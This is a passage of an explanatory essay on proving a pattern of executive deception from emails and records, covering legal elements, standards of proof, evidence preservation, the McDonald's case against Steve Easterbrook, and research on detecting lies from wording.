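# Proving a Pattern of Executive Deception from Messages and Records

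## What has to be proved, by whom and to what standard

Boards, regulators and courts sometimes have to decide from written records whether the head of an organisation has deceived the people who relied on that person for information. Deception here means causing someone to believe what one knows or suspects is false, whether through a false statement, a true statement chosen to mislead, or a deliberate omission. The records are mostly ordinary emails, chat messages, minutes and memos. Often someone has already compiled them, with commentary, into a dossier meant to show how the person has behaved. The best-known recent example concerns Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back in the job within days.

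Suppose a board receives forty screenshots from someone who believes they show that the chief executive lies. A genuine screenshot establishes little more than that certain words went from one person to another on a certain date. It usually doesn't show whether the words were false, whether the sender knew it or whether anyone believed them. The answers may be in other documents, or in none. How sure the board has to be depends on what it intends to do about the findings.

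### The elements of a single deception

An accusation of deception has five parts. Someone made a statement, or left out something the other person needed to know. The belief this produced was false. The speaker knew it was false, or suspected so and went ahead anyway. The matter was important enough that it could affect a decision. A particular recipient came to hold the false belief. Records can strongly support one part and contain no evidence of another, and the speaker's state of mind is usually the hardest part to prove from documents.

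Lying differs slightly from deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A liar can therefore say something true by accident, as when a prisoner in a Sartre story tries to mislead his guards by inventing a hiding place for his comrade and happens to name the right one. A lie also doesn't have to be believed, whereas deceiving people requires misleading them successfully. A chief executive whose story the directors saw through at once may therefore have lied to them but did not deceive them.

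Deception without lying is probably the harder problem in a boardroom. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She answers that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Silence can also deceive. Some writers count all of this as lying, so when a covering memo lists thirty "lies", it helps to know what its author meant by the word before counting them.

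The words of a statement are rarely enough to show whether it was a lie. Suppose a chief executive tells her board on 3 March, "The security audit will be finished before launch," and the product launches on 1 April with no audit. If her calendar still showed a booking that the auditors had cancelled without telling her, she made an error. If she meant what she said but cut the audit in mid-March to save money, she broke a promise (and perhaps owed the board an update, which is a different complaint). If she knew the auditors were running late but thought they would probably finish in time, she gave an optimistic forecast. If she had cancelled the audit herself on 2 March, she lied. A screenshot of her message would be identical in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other records, such as a calendar entry, a budget email, a progress report or a cancellation notice, and above all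 the dates on them.

Fraud requires scienter, which means knowing that a statement is false or, in many cases, being reckless about whether it is. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), described scienter as "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The plaintiffs in that case sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires scienter. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 does not. Under section 11, a buyer need only show a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, and the company that issued the securities is liable almost automatically, even for an innocent mistake. A court can therefore hold a company liable for a false statement without finding that anybody was dishonest, so a lost lawsuit doesn't by itself prove that anyone lied.

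Recklessness falls between deliberate deception and carelessness. In 1983 the Supreme Court noted that the appeals courts that had considered the question accepted recklessness as enough for section 10(b), but it left the question open. The British test, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports from *Markou v FCA* (2024), requires that the person was aware of a risk that the result would follow, and that taking the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances as the person understood them. An executive who never noticed the risk is therefore careless rather than reckless. One who suspects that the audit has slipped, avoids asking, and reassures the board anyway is reckless. Similarly, on one philosophical definition in the encyclopedia, a man with no belief about whether a bridge is safe deceives his friend if he convinces her that it is safe and it turns out to be dangerous.

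The case against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, centred on a letter that Barclays sent to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, with his approval. The letter played down his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein and misstated when they were last in contact. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) contrasts it with Staley's own emails, which described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. Staley challenged the FCA's decision and lost in June 2025. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), the tribunal found that he knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it, and that he recklessly misled the regulator by doing so. The recklessness finding concerned the letter's effect on the regulator, not his knowledge of its contents. Both findings rested on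 his approval of the letter, so he did not need to have written it.

A statement is material if it mattered to the decision of the person who received it, and requiring materiality excludes small untruths. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would have thought it important. A board can apply the same test to a reasonable director, considering whether the truth would have changed a vote or at least prompted a question. A false claim such as "I've read your memo" may not be material. Because the test is objective, it helps when witnesses who have since fallen out with the executive remember everything as important.

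A private investor who sues for securities fraud has to prove reliance on the false statement. Similarly, an inquiry into a chief executive has to establish what the directors believed at the time. If one of them had already received the auditors' cancellation notice, the chief executive may have lied to the board without deceiving that director.

### One lie, a pattern, a character

Readers of a dossier tend to conflate three conclusions. The narrowest is that the chief executive lied once, on a specific date, to specific people, about a specific audit. Proving it requires proving every element above for that one statement.

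A pattern is a set of incidents that together support a conclusion about intent or habitual conduct better than any one of them does. Adding examples does not establish a pattern unless the incidents have something relevant in common, and somebody should also ask how many accurate statements the compiler left out. Courts have their own rules for combining incidents.

The broadest conclusion is that the person is untrustworthy. This is a claim about character, so it is in effect a prediction about the person's future statements. It is often what a board most wants to know, but the documents support it less directly than any other conclusion.

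Propensity reasoning means arguing that someone did a thing because they are the sort of person who does such things. It can distort a dossier without anyone noticing. For example, a compiler who already distrusts the chief executive reads an ambiguous message as a lie, adds it to the file, and then cites the file as grounds for distrust. That argument is circular, because the compiler's distrust determined how the message was read.

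Too few examples can also mislead. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that a decision-maker might rely on "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct", when everyone behaves oddly at some time. The same concern applies to executives' messages, because a chief executive who sends twenty thousand a year will send a few that look bad in isolation.

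A serious consequence can follow without proof of a pattern. The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) separates the question of whether Staley acted without integrity or openness over the letter from the question of whether he was a fit and proper person to hold a senior role. The tribunal relied on that letter in upholding the FCA's ban on senior posts. Fitness for a role is narrower than character because it concerns whether a regulator can rely on what a person in that post tells it.

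### How sure a decision-maker has to be

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before making a finding. *Addington* describes three standards and explains them by who bears the risk of error. In an ordinary civil dispute, the claim must be more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk about equally. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in American law, the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and society bears almost all of the risk. Clear and convincing evidence is the standard between these two. Some American jurisdictions require it for civil fraud because a mistaken finding damages the defendant's reputation as well as their finances.

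Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *F* the harm of a finding against an honest person and *M* the harm of missing a real deceiver. Making the finding does less expected harm than not making it when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If the false finding is three times as harmful, the threshold is 0.75, and if ten times, about 0.91. Courts do not normally give jurors figures like these. The justices in *Addington* conceded that no empirical study directly addressed how jurors understand the three standards of proof, and suspected that jurors understand the middle one, clear and convincing evidence, least well.

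An accusation of fraud does not automatically raise the standard of proof. In the speedway case, the appeals court had required clear and convincing evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it on that point, holding that the disgrace of a fraud finding did not justify a standard that put defrauded investors at a disadvantage. Two years earlier, in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Court had approved the same more-likely-than-not standard for hearings before the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The sanctions in that case included a permanent bar from the man's profession. Britain's financial regulator also applies the balance of probabilities when deciding whether someone was reckless, so a regulator in either country can end a career on evidence that would not support a criminal conviction.

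Applying any of these standards one element at a time, as courts generally do, can be misleading. Suppose a board thinks it 80% likely that the statement about the audit was false, 70% likely that the chief executive knew this if it was, and 80% likely that the statement mattered if both are true. Each figure is well above 50%, but the chance that all three hold is about 45%. Legal theorists have argued for decades about what courts should do with this result, but a board that only wants to know whether its chief executive probably deceived it should multiply the probabilities.

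The identity of the decision-maker fixes both the threshold and the evidence within reach.

| Who decides | Power to obtain documents | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Full access to company accounts and devices; little hold over personal phones or outsiders | None fixed by law for dismissal without cause; otherwise whatever the contract requires |
| Outside law firm | Only what the client hands over and what witnesses volunteer | Set by its instructions, commonly more likely than not |
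| Civil court | Parties can demand each other's documents and subpoena third parties | Balance of probabilities; clear and convincing evidence for fraud in some US jurisdictions |
| Criminal court | Prosecutors can use search warrants and subpoenas | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Regulator | Statutory power to demand documents and answers, strongest over firms it supervises | Usually the balance of probabilities |
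| Journalist | No power to compel; relies on sources, leaks and public filings | No legal standard for publishing; defamation law penalises some errors |

These differences matter when one body considers another's conclusion as evidence. An accusation can be probably true even though the defendant was acquitted. A law firm that found no proof may never have seen the personal phone on which the conversation took place. For journalists, the burden of proof depends heavily on the country. In England, a publisher who relies on truth as a defence to a libel claim has to prove it. In the United States, a public figure has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is the scienter question applied to the journalist.

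### Why a board can dismiss without proof

A board can ordinarily replace a chief executive without proving deception. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the company's affairs under the board's direction, and the next section leaves officers' terms to the bylaws or the board. A chief executive who also sits on the board keeps that seat unless the shareholders vote to remove them. According to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Appeal of Chancery Ruling on Ouster of CEO by Board* (2013), the court in *Klaassen v. Allegro* treated it as settled that hiring, monitoring and firing the chief executive is among a board's most important tasks.

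The Delaware Court of Chancery's *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026) concerns the dismissal of Arthur Demoulas as chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Demoulas ran the company well but resisted his directors. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026) reports the judge's finding that he kept budgets and property deals from them. In 2025, after two independent sources reported preparations for an employee walkout, the board suspended him, commissioned an investigation and eventually dismissed him without cause. Demoulas argued that the directors had acted inequitably and were doing the bidding of his sisters, who own most of the shares.

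Demoulas lost largely because the burden of proof was on him. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that independent, disinterested directors acted properly. As the law firm Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) explains, Demoulas therefore had to prove bad faith or a lack of due care, and the directors did not have to prove that he was planning a walkout. The court held that even how much information to gather before acting was a business judgment. A board may not affirmatively deceive a chief executive who is also a director, though it may surprise one.

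This latitude is sensible because Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors who have come to doubt those reports can hardly keep relying on them in good faith, so suspicion well short of proof already interferes with their work. The threshold formula also supports this latitude. If keeping a dishonest chief executive would cost the company four times as much as losing an honest one, replacement makes sense once the probability of dishonesty passes one in five. This calculation leaves out the harm to the person dismissed, unless the board chooses to count it.

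Many chief executives are owed severance unless the board dismisses them for "cause", which their contracts usually define. Where an employer has made only an implied promise not to dismiss without good cause, the California Supreme Court's *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc* (1998) gives the default rule in that state. An insurance brokerage had dismissed a senior vice-president after two colleagues accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The jury decided that he had not done it and set his lost pay at $1.78 million. The court ordered a new trial because the jury should instead have decided whether the employer had reached its conclusion honestly, on substantial evidence, after an adequate investigation that gave the employee notice of the accusation and a chance to respond. Justice Kennard disagreed, and would have let an employer rely only on misconduct that actually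 happened. Michigan's courts had already taken that approach, leaving the jury to decide the facts.

A board acting in good faith can lawfully dismiss a chief executive who was in fact honest, even under some promises to dismiss only for good cause. But if the board announces that the chief executive lied, she may sue over the statement. "She deceived us about the audit" is a factual claim about a named person, whereas "we have lost confidence" describes the directors' own state of mind.

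## Setting up the inquiry and securing the records

A board can often replace its chief executive on suspicion alone. If it also wants to withhold her severance, say publicly that she lied, or give a regulator an account of what happened, it needs an inquiry whose findings will survive a challenge. The quality of those findings depends heavily on what the directors do in the first few days, before anyone has read a message.

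### Who commissions it, who conducts it and how far it goes

Whoever commissions an inquiry can usually narrow it, slow it down or end it. The full board has the clearest authority, but the chief executive often sits on it and can ask for its papers. The general counsel could start the same afternoon and knows where the records are, but normally reports to the chief executive. Boards therefore tend to give the job to a committee of directors who hold no management post, though this doesn't guarantee independence. A director who owes his seat to the chief executive is a poor choice. So is the director who compiled the dossier, who should be a witness instead because she would be judging her own reading of the messages. If every director was involved in the events, the board can appoint new ones for the purpose, which takes some weeks and will probably cause an argument about who picks them.

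The committee then has to choose investigators. In-house lawyers know the people and cost little, but they would be questioning their own boss. The company's regular law firm also knows the business, but it may have advised on the events in dispute and presumably wants to keep the company as a client. A firm that has never worked for the company avoids both problems, but it has to learn the business, and the company still pays its fees. Forensic accountants and data specialists are often better than lawyers at reconstructing events from records. In the United States, they usually work under the lawyers' direction so that the lawyers' privilege can extend to their work.

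An inquiry with a narrow scope, such as whether the chief executive knew on 3 March that the security audit would not happen, is quick and keeps investigators out of matters that are none of the board's business, but it can't reveal a pattern. A mandate to find out whether she is honest has no natural end and encourages investigators to infer particular lies from her general character. A workable compromise is to list the statements in question, the people who received them and the period to search, and to let the investigators ask the committee to widen the scope when they find something. The list should include everything she told the board on the same subject, whether accurate or suspect.

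### Whether to write a report, and who reads it

Lawyer-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications made to get legal advice. In the United States it can cover interviews that a company's lawyers hold with its employees. The privilege belongs to the company, so the lawyers normally begin by warning the employee that the company may later decide to reveal what she tells them. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and an existing email does not become privileged just because a lawyer later reads it.

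The argument for privilege is that it encourages witnesses to be candid. A finance manager is more likely to admit that she heard the chief executive cancel the audit if her account won't automatically reach the lawyers of every shareholder who sues. But privilege also lets a board withhold the findings from staff, investors and the public, including any that embarrass the directors. OpenAI, for instance, published only a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal.

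Most US appeals courts hold that a company that gives privileged material to a regulator can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. Privilege is narrower in England and generally doesn't cover interviews with ordinary employees unless litigation is expected.

Some boards ask for an oral report because it leaves less for an opponent to demand and less to leak. But a year later the directors may disagree about what it said, and a new board or a regulator has nothing to check. In a written report, the investigators have to tie each conclusion to a document, and the accused person has something definite to answer. A board can get most of both advantages by commissioning two documents, a factual account that it intends to release and a separate memo of legal advice that it doesn't. The committee should choose the format before the first interview, because the investigators have to tell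 witnesses who may read their evidence. Whatever it chooses, the chief executive needs to know the accusations and see the main documents, so that she has the chance to respond that *Cotran* requires.

### Securing the records

The committee should secure the records before it interviews anyone, and if possible before the chief executive hears of the inquiry. An administrator who doesn't report to her can switch off automatic deletion and copy the accounts in an evening. The committee should wait until this is done to send a preservation notice, which tells people to keep everything relevant and stop deleting. If it sends the notice without copying the accounts first, each recipient can decide what to keep. Outsiders who expect a dispute can also demand that a company preserve its records, as happened to OpenAI in 2026.

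A custodian is a person whose accounts and devices the investigators search. In the audit example, the chief executive is the obvious custodian but may be the least useful. Her assistant keeps the calendar, the head of security has the progress reports, someone in finance received the budget email, and whoever dealt with the auditors probably has the cancellation notice. Copies in their accounts survive even if she deletes her own. The auditors have copies too, but the board can only request them because the auditors are an outside firm.

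A phone and a server can hold different versions of the same correspondence. The phone contains whatever its user has kept, including texts and app messages that never pass through the company's systems. The server may still hold emails that the user deleted from the phone, while a retention rule may have deleted others that remain on the phone. Investigators therefore need both. They usually copy each source whole and compute a digital fingerprint of the copy so they can later show that nobody has altered it.

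Metadata is the data a system records about a message or file, including when someone sent, opened or edited it. If the chief executive cancels the audit at 5 p.m. on 2 March in San Francisco, a server set to Universal Time will record the cancellation at 1 a.m. on 3 March, the same date as her assurance to the board. A reader who overlooks the time zone may put the two events in the wrong order.

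A screenshot carries almost none of this information, and its maker chose where it begins and ends. Suppose the dossier contains a screenshot of the chief executive's message "Just tell them it's on track." On its own, it looks like an instruction to lie. In the full thread, it answers a message from the head of security: "Auditors confirmed for the 20th. Do the directors need the details?" Investigators should use a screenshot to locate and obtain the original. If they can't find it, the committee should know which of its findings depend on screenshots.

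### When messages are gone

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that someone should have kept. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. It applies only if a party was in litigation or should have anticipated it, failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records, and can't restore or replace them from another source. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure that harm and no more. The judge may go further only after finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information. In that case, according to the rule's text as published by the e-Discovery Team, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case. Lawyers call the presumption an adverse inference.

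The rule took this form in December 2015. Until then, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. The change applies only to electronic records, so some courts may still allow the inference when someone carelessly loses a paper notebook. Requiring intent makes sense as a matter of evidence, because people who lose records by accident lose helpful and harmful ones alike, whereas someone who destroys records to keep them from an opponent presumably thinks they would be damaging.

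Proving intent is hard. Allman (2024) reads the test as requiring a specific intent to deprive the other party of the information. Sidley (2024) describes a New York case in which the defendant added relevant custodians to its preservation notice three days after their data was deleted. The court imposed sanctions but found no intent to deprive, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay.

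Courts have issued three rulings on similar facts about Google's internal chats. Google's system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history setting on. The Department of Justice (2023) pointed out in a motion for sanctions that turning on history partway through a conversation saved only the later messages. The department argued that Google should have suspended automatic deletion in mid-2019, when it could reasonably expect the government's lawsuit over its search business.

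The issue first reached a hearing in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over Google's app store. Judge James Donato observed that Google had left preservation to the discretion of each employee who received a notice. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defence that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule doesn't demand perfection. Google also argued that the plaintiffs had not explained why chats would contain anything missing from the mass of contracts, emails and data it had produced. That is a serious argument in an antitrust case, where much of the evidence is contracts and market data. It would be weaker in an inquiry into what a chief executive knew on a particular afternoon, because people tend to reveal their knowledge in informal messages.

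Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant chats. As a remedy he considered proportionate, he told the jury that it could infer, but did not have to, that the missing messages were unfavourable to Google. The jury found unanimously for Epic in December 2023. It had also heard forty-five witnesses and received more than three hundred documents, so nobody can say how much the instruction contributed. In a later order in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Donato also criticised Google employees, including the chief executive, for improperly claiming lawyer-client privilege to keep communications secret. A committee investigating its own company can read such messages, since the privilege belongs to the company. It should check that its search software doesn't automatically exclude everything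 with "privileged" in the subject line.

In the search case, Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* reports, Judge Amit Mehta was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail, but he imposed no sanction. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) notes that he gave the subject three pages of a 286-page decision. In the advertising-technology case in April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to impose sanctions "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain Ad Tech Markets* (2025). She added that her decision "should not be understood as condoning Google's failure to preserve chat evidence".

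Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries, and both found Google liable on the evidence that remained. According to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, plaintiffs in a related New York case argued in May 2025 that an adverse inference had been unnecessary in those cases. They had a stake in this argument because they were seeking an adverse inference themselves, but it fits the outcomes.

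Rule 37(e) doesn't bind a board, which can draw whatever conclusion seems reasonable from a gap in the record, but the rule's distinction between carelessness and intent is still useful. A board learns very little about one executive's honesty from a company-wide setting that deletes everyone's chats, but it learns much more if she moved her conversations to a disappearing-message app the day after receiving a preservation notice. Accusers use such tools too. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he sent directors his memo about Altman by disappearing email.

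### McDonald's and Steve Easterbrook

McDonald's investigated its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in October 2019 and accepted his account. It investigated him again in July 2020 and sued him. The outcomes differed mainly because the investigators looked in different places.

The 2019 inquiry was well designed in some respects. According to the complaint attached to the McDonald's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company learned on 16 October that Easterbrook might have had a prohibited relationship with an employee. The independent directors met immediately and hired independent outside lawyers. The employee described a consensual relationship of a few weeks, conducted by text message and video call, and Easterbrook confirmed this. He denied ever having had a sexual relationship with any other employee when the lawyers asked. They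 then searched the images, videos and remaining texts on his company phone and found nothing that contradicted his denial.

On 26 October, ten days after the allegation, the directors received the lawyers' report and decided to dismiss Easterbrook. Dismissal for cause would have cost him all his severance, but the company would have had to prove "dishonesty, fraud, illegality or moral turpitude" to defend it. The directors doubted that the conduct they knew about would qualify, so they agreed to treat his departure as "without cause". The SEC (2023) later valued the separation agreement at more than $40 million.

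An anonymous report in July 2020 alleged a relationship with a second employee. This time the investigators searched Easterbrook's email account on the company's servers and found photographs he had sent from his work address to his personal one. According to McDonald's, the photographs showed that he had had physical relationships with three other employees. McDonald's alleged that he had deleted the emails from his phone to hide them, without realising that copies remained on the server. The date stamps on the photographs ran from late 2018 to early 2019, months before his denial to the lawyers. The company said they also showed that he had approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to one of the women within days of a sexual encounter with her.

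The first search missed these emails because the lawyers looked on a phone. That was a sensible place to start, since the relationship they knew about had taken place on two mobile phones. But they had asked Easterbrook about every employee he had ever worked with, and they tested his answer against a device whose contents he controlled, even though the company already had the server copy. The law firm Farrell Fritz titled its commentary *No Internal Investigation Is Complete Without ESI*, meaning electronically stored information. The second search succeeded partly by luck, since it would probably have missed the photographs too if Easterbrook had kept them on a personal phone.

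McDonald's sued Easterbrook on 10 August 2020, alleging fraud and breach of his duties as an officer and director. Because the attorney-client privilege belonged to the company, it could publish what he had told its lawyers. According to the trade magazine Restaurant Business, Easterbrook's lawyers replied that the information was not new, since it had been on the company's servers from the start. They argued that McDonald's already had it when it negotiated his departure. This complicates the question of whether the company relied on what he said, because a company can possess a document that none of its directors has read.

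In *McDonald's Corporation v. Stephen J. Easterbrook*, Vice Chancellor Slights (2021) refused to dismiss the suit. He held that Easterbrook could use the server argument at trial, but that McDonald's had plausibly alleged that it was entitled to believe its chief executive. Easterbrook also argued that the separation agreement replaced all earlier statements. Slights answered that a standard clause of this kind doesn't excuse fraud, and that an executive who wants such protection has to bargain for explicit wording. The board had also preserved the company's claims against Easterbrook in the agreement, while he gave up his claims against the company.

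No trial followed, so no court decided whether Easterbrook had lied. In December 2021 he returned shares and cash then worth more than $105 million, according to *McDonald's successfully resolves lawsuit against Steve Easterbrook* (2021). He apologised for failing "at times to uphold McDonald's values", but did not mention lying in his published statement. In January 2023 the SEC found that he had violated the anti-fraud laws because he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that his silence about the other relationships would affect what McDonald's told investors. He accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, without admitting or denying the findings.

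The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not telling investors that the company had used its discretion in calling the dismissal "without cause". The SEC did not fine the company, partly because McDonald's had volunteered information that it could have withheld. Regulators can reward a company for sharing what an inquiry finds.

### Estimating what a search missed

McDonald's learned about its missed emails from an anonymous tip. An inquiry can estimate some of its own omissions without a tip. Suppose the investigators have collected 500,000 messages, too many to read. They use search terms to select 30,000, read those and mark 3,000 as relevant. They then draw 1,500 at random from the 470,000 unread messages, read them all and find 6 that are relevant.

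Six in 1,500 is 0.4%, and 0.4% of 470,000 is 1,880. The search therefore found 3,000 of an estimated 4,880 relevant messages, or about 61%, a share known as the search's recall. A board told only that its lawyers "reviewed 30,000 documents" would probably guess a much higher figure.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only six relevant messages. A 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in sampling, runs from about 700 missed messages to about 4,100, which puts recall anywhere between 42% and 81%. Reading 6,000 messages and finding 24 relevant ones would give the same central estimate but narrow the range for recall to roughly 52% to 71%. Even if the sample of 1,500 had contained no relevant messages, as many as 940 could plausibly have been missed. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise relevant messages. The investigators can test this by adding messages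 already known to be relevant to the sample without telling the reviewers.

The investigators should read the six messages closely as well as count them. If all six are duplicates of calendar invitations, more searching may not be worth the money. If one refers to the audit by a nickname that nobody had searched for, the investigators should add the nickname and run the search again. Recall counts every message equally, but the only message that proves what the chief executive knew could be among the 1,880 missed.

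Sampling also can't detect messages that investigators never collected. In 2019, McDonald's lawyers could have read every item on Easterbrook's phone, calculated a recall of 100%, and still missed the emails that contradicted him, because those were on a server they hadn't searched.

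## Searching the records: what research on lie detection supports

Search terms will find the messages about the audit, but neither software nor a director who has read the chief executive's emails for years can safely call a single message a lie because of its wording. Psychologists, linguists and accounting researchers have studied for decades whether wording reveals lies. On average, liars speak and write slightly differently from honest people, but the differences are small and vary a great deal with the circumstances.

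### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished documents in which 24,483 people tried to separate lies from truths. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, each made by a different stranger and lasting under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies. The judges had no special training, no equipment and no way to check the facts. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies.

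Average accuracy across 292 groups ranged from 31% to 73%. Much of that spread is luck, because many groups judged few statements. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true averages vary between studies with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

Some of their comparisons apply to reading emails. People judged truthfulness about as accurately from written transcripts as from sound recordings or video with sound, so a reader probably loses little by not seeing the writer's face. In experiments that varied preparation time, liars who could prepare were slightly harder to catch, and people writing emails have time to prepare. Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who had not. But judges also seem more inclined to believe familiar speakers, so a director who has worked with the chief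 executive for ten years may be too trusting.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence such as these judgments. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. These judges labeled 48% of the lies as lies, but also 39% of the truths, so a verdict of "that's a lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A director's hunch of that quality should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether an executive lied.

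These experiments also differed from an office in their mix of lies and truths. Of the 384 groups of judges, 343 judged exactly half lies and half truths. The base rate of lies (how common they are overall) is presumably far lower in ordinary correspondence. If 2% of the statements had been lies, the same judges would have been right about 61% of the time, because they are better at recognising truths. Someone who believed everything would have been right 98% of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data with this problem in mind. It starts from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. That habit is sensible when nearly everyone is telling the truth, but it also benefits habitual liars.

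There are two common explanations for the poor scores. One is that people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes, for instance, that people across cultures, religions and languages believe liars avoid eye contact. The other is that liars and truth-tellers behave almost the same way. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the signs people use with the signs that actually accompany lying, and favored the second explanation. If they are right, training can't help much, because the differences are so small.

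### What liars' wording has in common

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay, Malone and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying, in behaviour as well as speech. Liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their accounts also contained fewer ordinary imperfections than honest accounts. Many of the signs had only a weak link to lying or no detectable link.

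Researchers usually measure a sign of lying by the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller, in standard deviations. For negative remarks and complaints, DePaulo and colleagues found a gap of 0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar will be more negative than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 56% of the time.

Even gaps like this may be exaggerated. In an experiment with twenty liars and twenty truth-tellers, a gap must be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.2, any significant result overstates it more than threefold. Journals prefer significant results, and for many signs only a few small experiments exist. Simulations suggest that this combination has greatly inflated many published estimates, and some researchers have recommended the signs with the most striking estimates for practical use.

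Software counts words the same way every time, which removes one source of error. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, combined 44 studies that used computer programs to count 79 features of language. Liars used fewer words, a less varied vocabulary and more denials. They used more angry words, though not more anxious or sad ones. They referred to themselves a little less and to other people a little more. Most of these effects were small, and Hauch called their average size "rather disappointing" compared with typical findings in social psychology. Contrary to expectation, truth-tellers used slightly more tentative words ("perhaps", "guess") than liars did, so these results don't support treating hedging as a sign of guilt.

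The circumstances could also reverse an effect. Liars describing something unpleasant said "I" less often than truth-tellers, while liars describing something neutral said it more often. Without knowing how the writer felt about the subject, an investigator can't tell whether frequent use of "I" suggests lying or honesty. Almost all the studies were in English, and the same word can be a sign of lying in one group of speakers and of honesty in another. Hauch cites an experiment in which North African participants used first-person pronouns most when lying and white British participants used them most when telling the truth.

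The length of an account is a weaker clue to lying when the account is typed, as emails are. Liars' accounts were shorter than honest ones by a gap of 0.33 when people wrote by hand and 0.26 when they spoke, but only 0.10 when they typed. One likely reason is that typists can revise. In an experiment that Hauch describes, a program secretly recorded people's keystrokes as they answered a computer interviewer, and those who were lying took longer and deleted more. Sent messages don't preserve these delays and deletions, although the edit history of a shared document may.

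Hauch checked whether journals had favoured striking results and thought this unlikely to threaten the conclusions, partly because several effects were larger in the unpublished studies. This gives some reassurance about publication bias, but less about small samples, which distort unpublished work too. Hauch was "rather skeptical at this time" that computer programs are effective lie detectors. The same research offers some support for human readers who look at content, such as how detailed an account is and how it fits its setting. Training in such content helped people more than training in body language did.

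### Earnings calls, Enron and one politician

Most experiments ask students to tell small lies to strangers, so their results may not carry over to chief executives. The closest test is *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012). It used 29,663 transcripts of quarterly calls in which US companies discussed their results with investors, from September 2003 to May 2007. Larcker and Zakolyukina extracted everything the chief executive or chief financial officer said on each call, which gave them 17,150 samples from chief executives and 16,032 from chief financial officers. They measured nineteen features of the language in each sample, such as length, pronouns and emotional words, and fitted a statistical model to predict whether the sample was deceptive.

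They labelled a call deceptive if the company later restated its accounts for that quarter and the restatement looked serious. They tried four definitions of "serious". The loosest required only that the restatement come with another sign of trouble, such as a late filing or a change of auditor, and under it about 14% of calls counted as deceptive. The strictest required an SEC enforcement release charging fraud or a material misstatement, and under it 274 of the chief executives' calls, or 1.6%, counted as deceptive.

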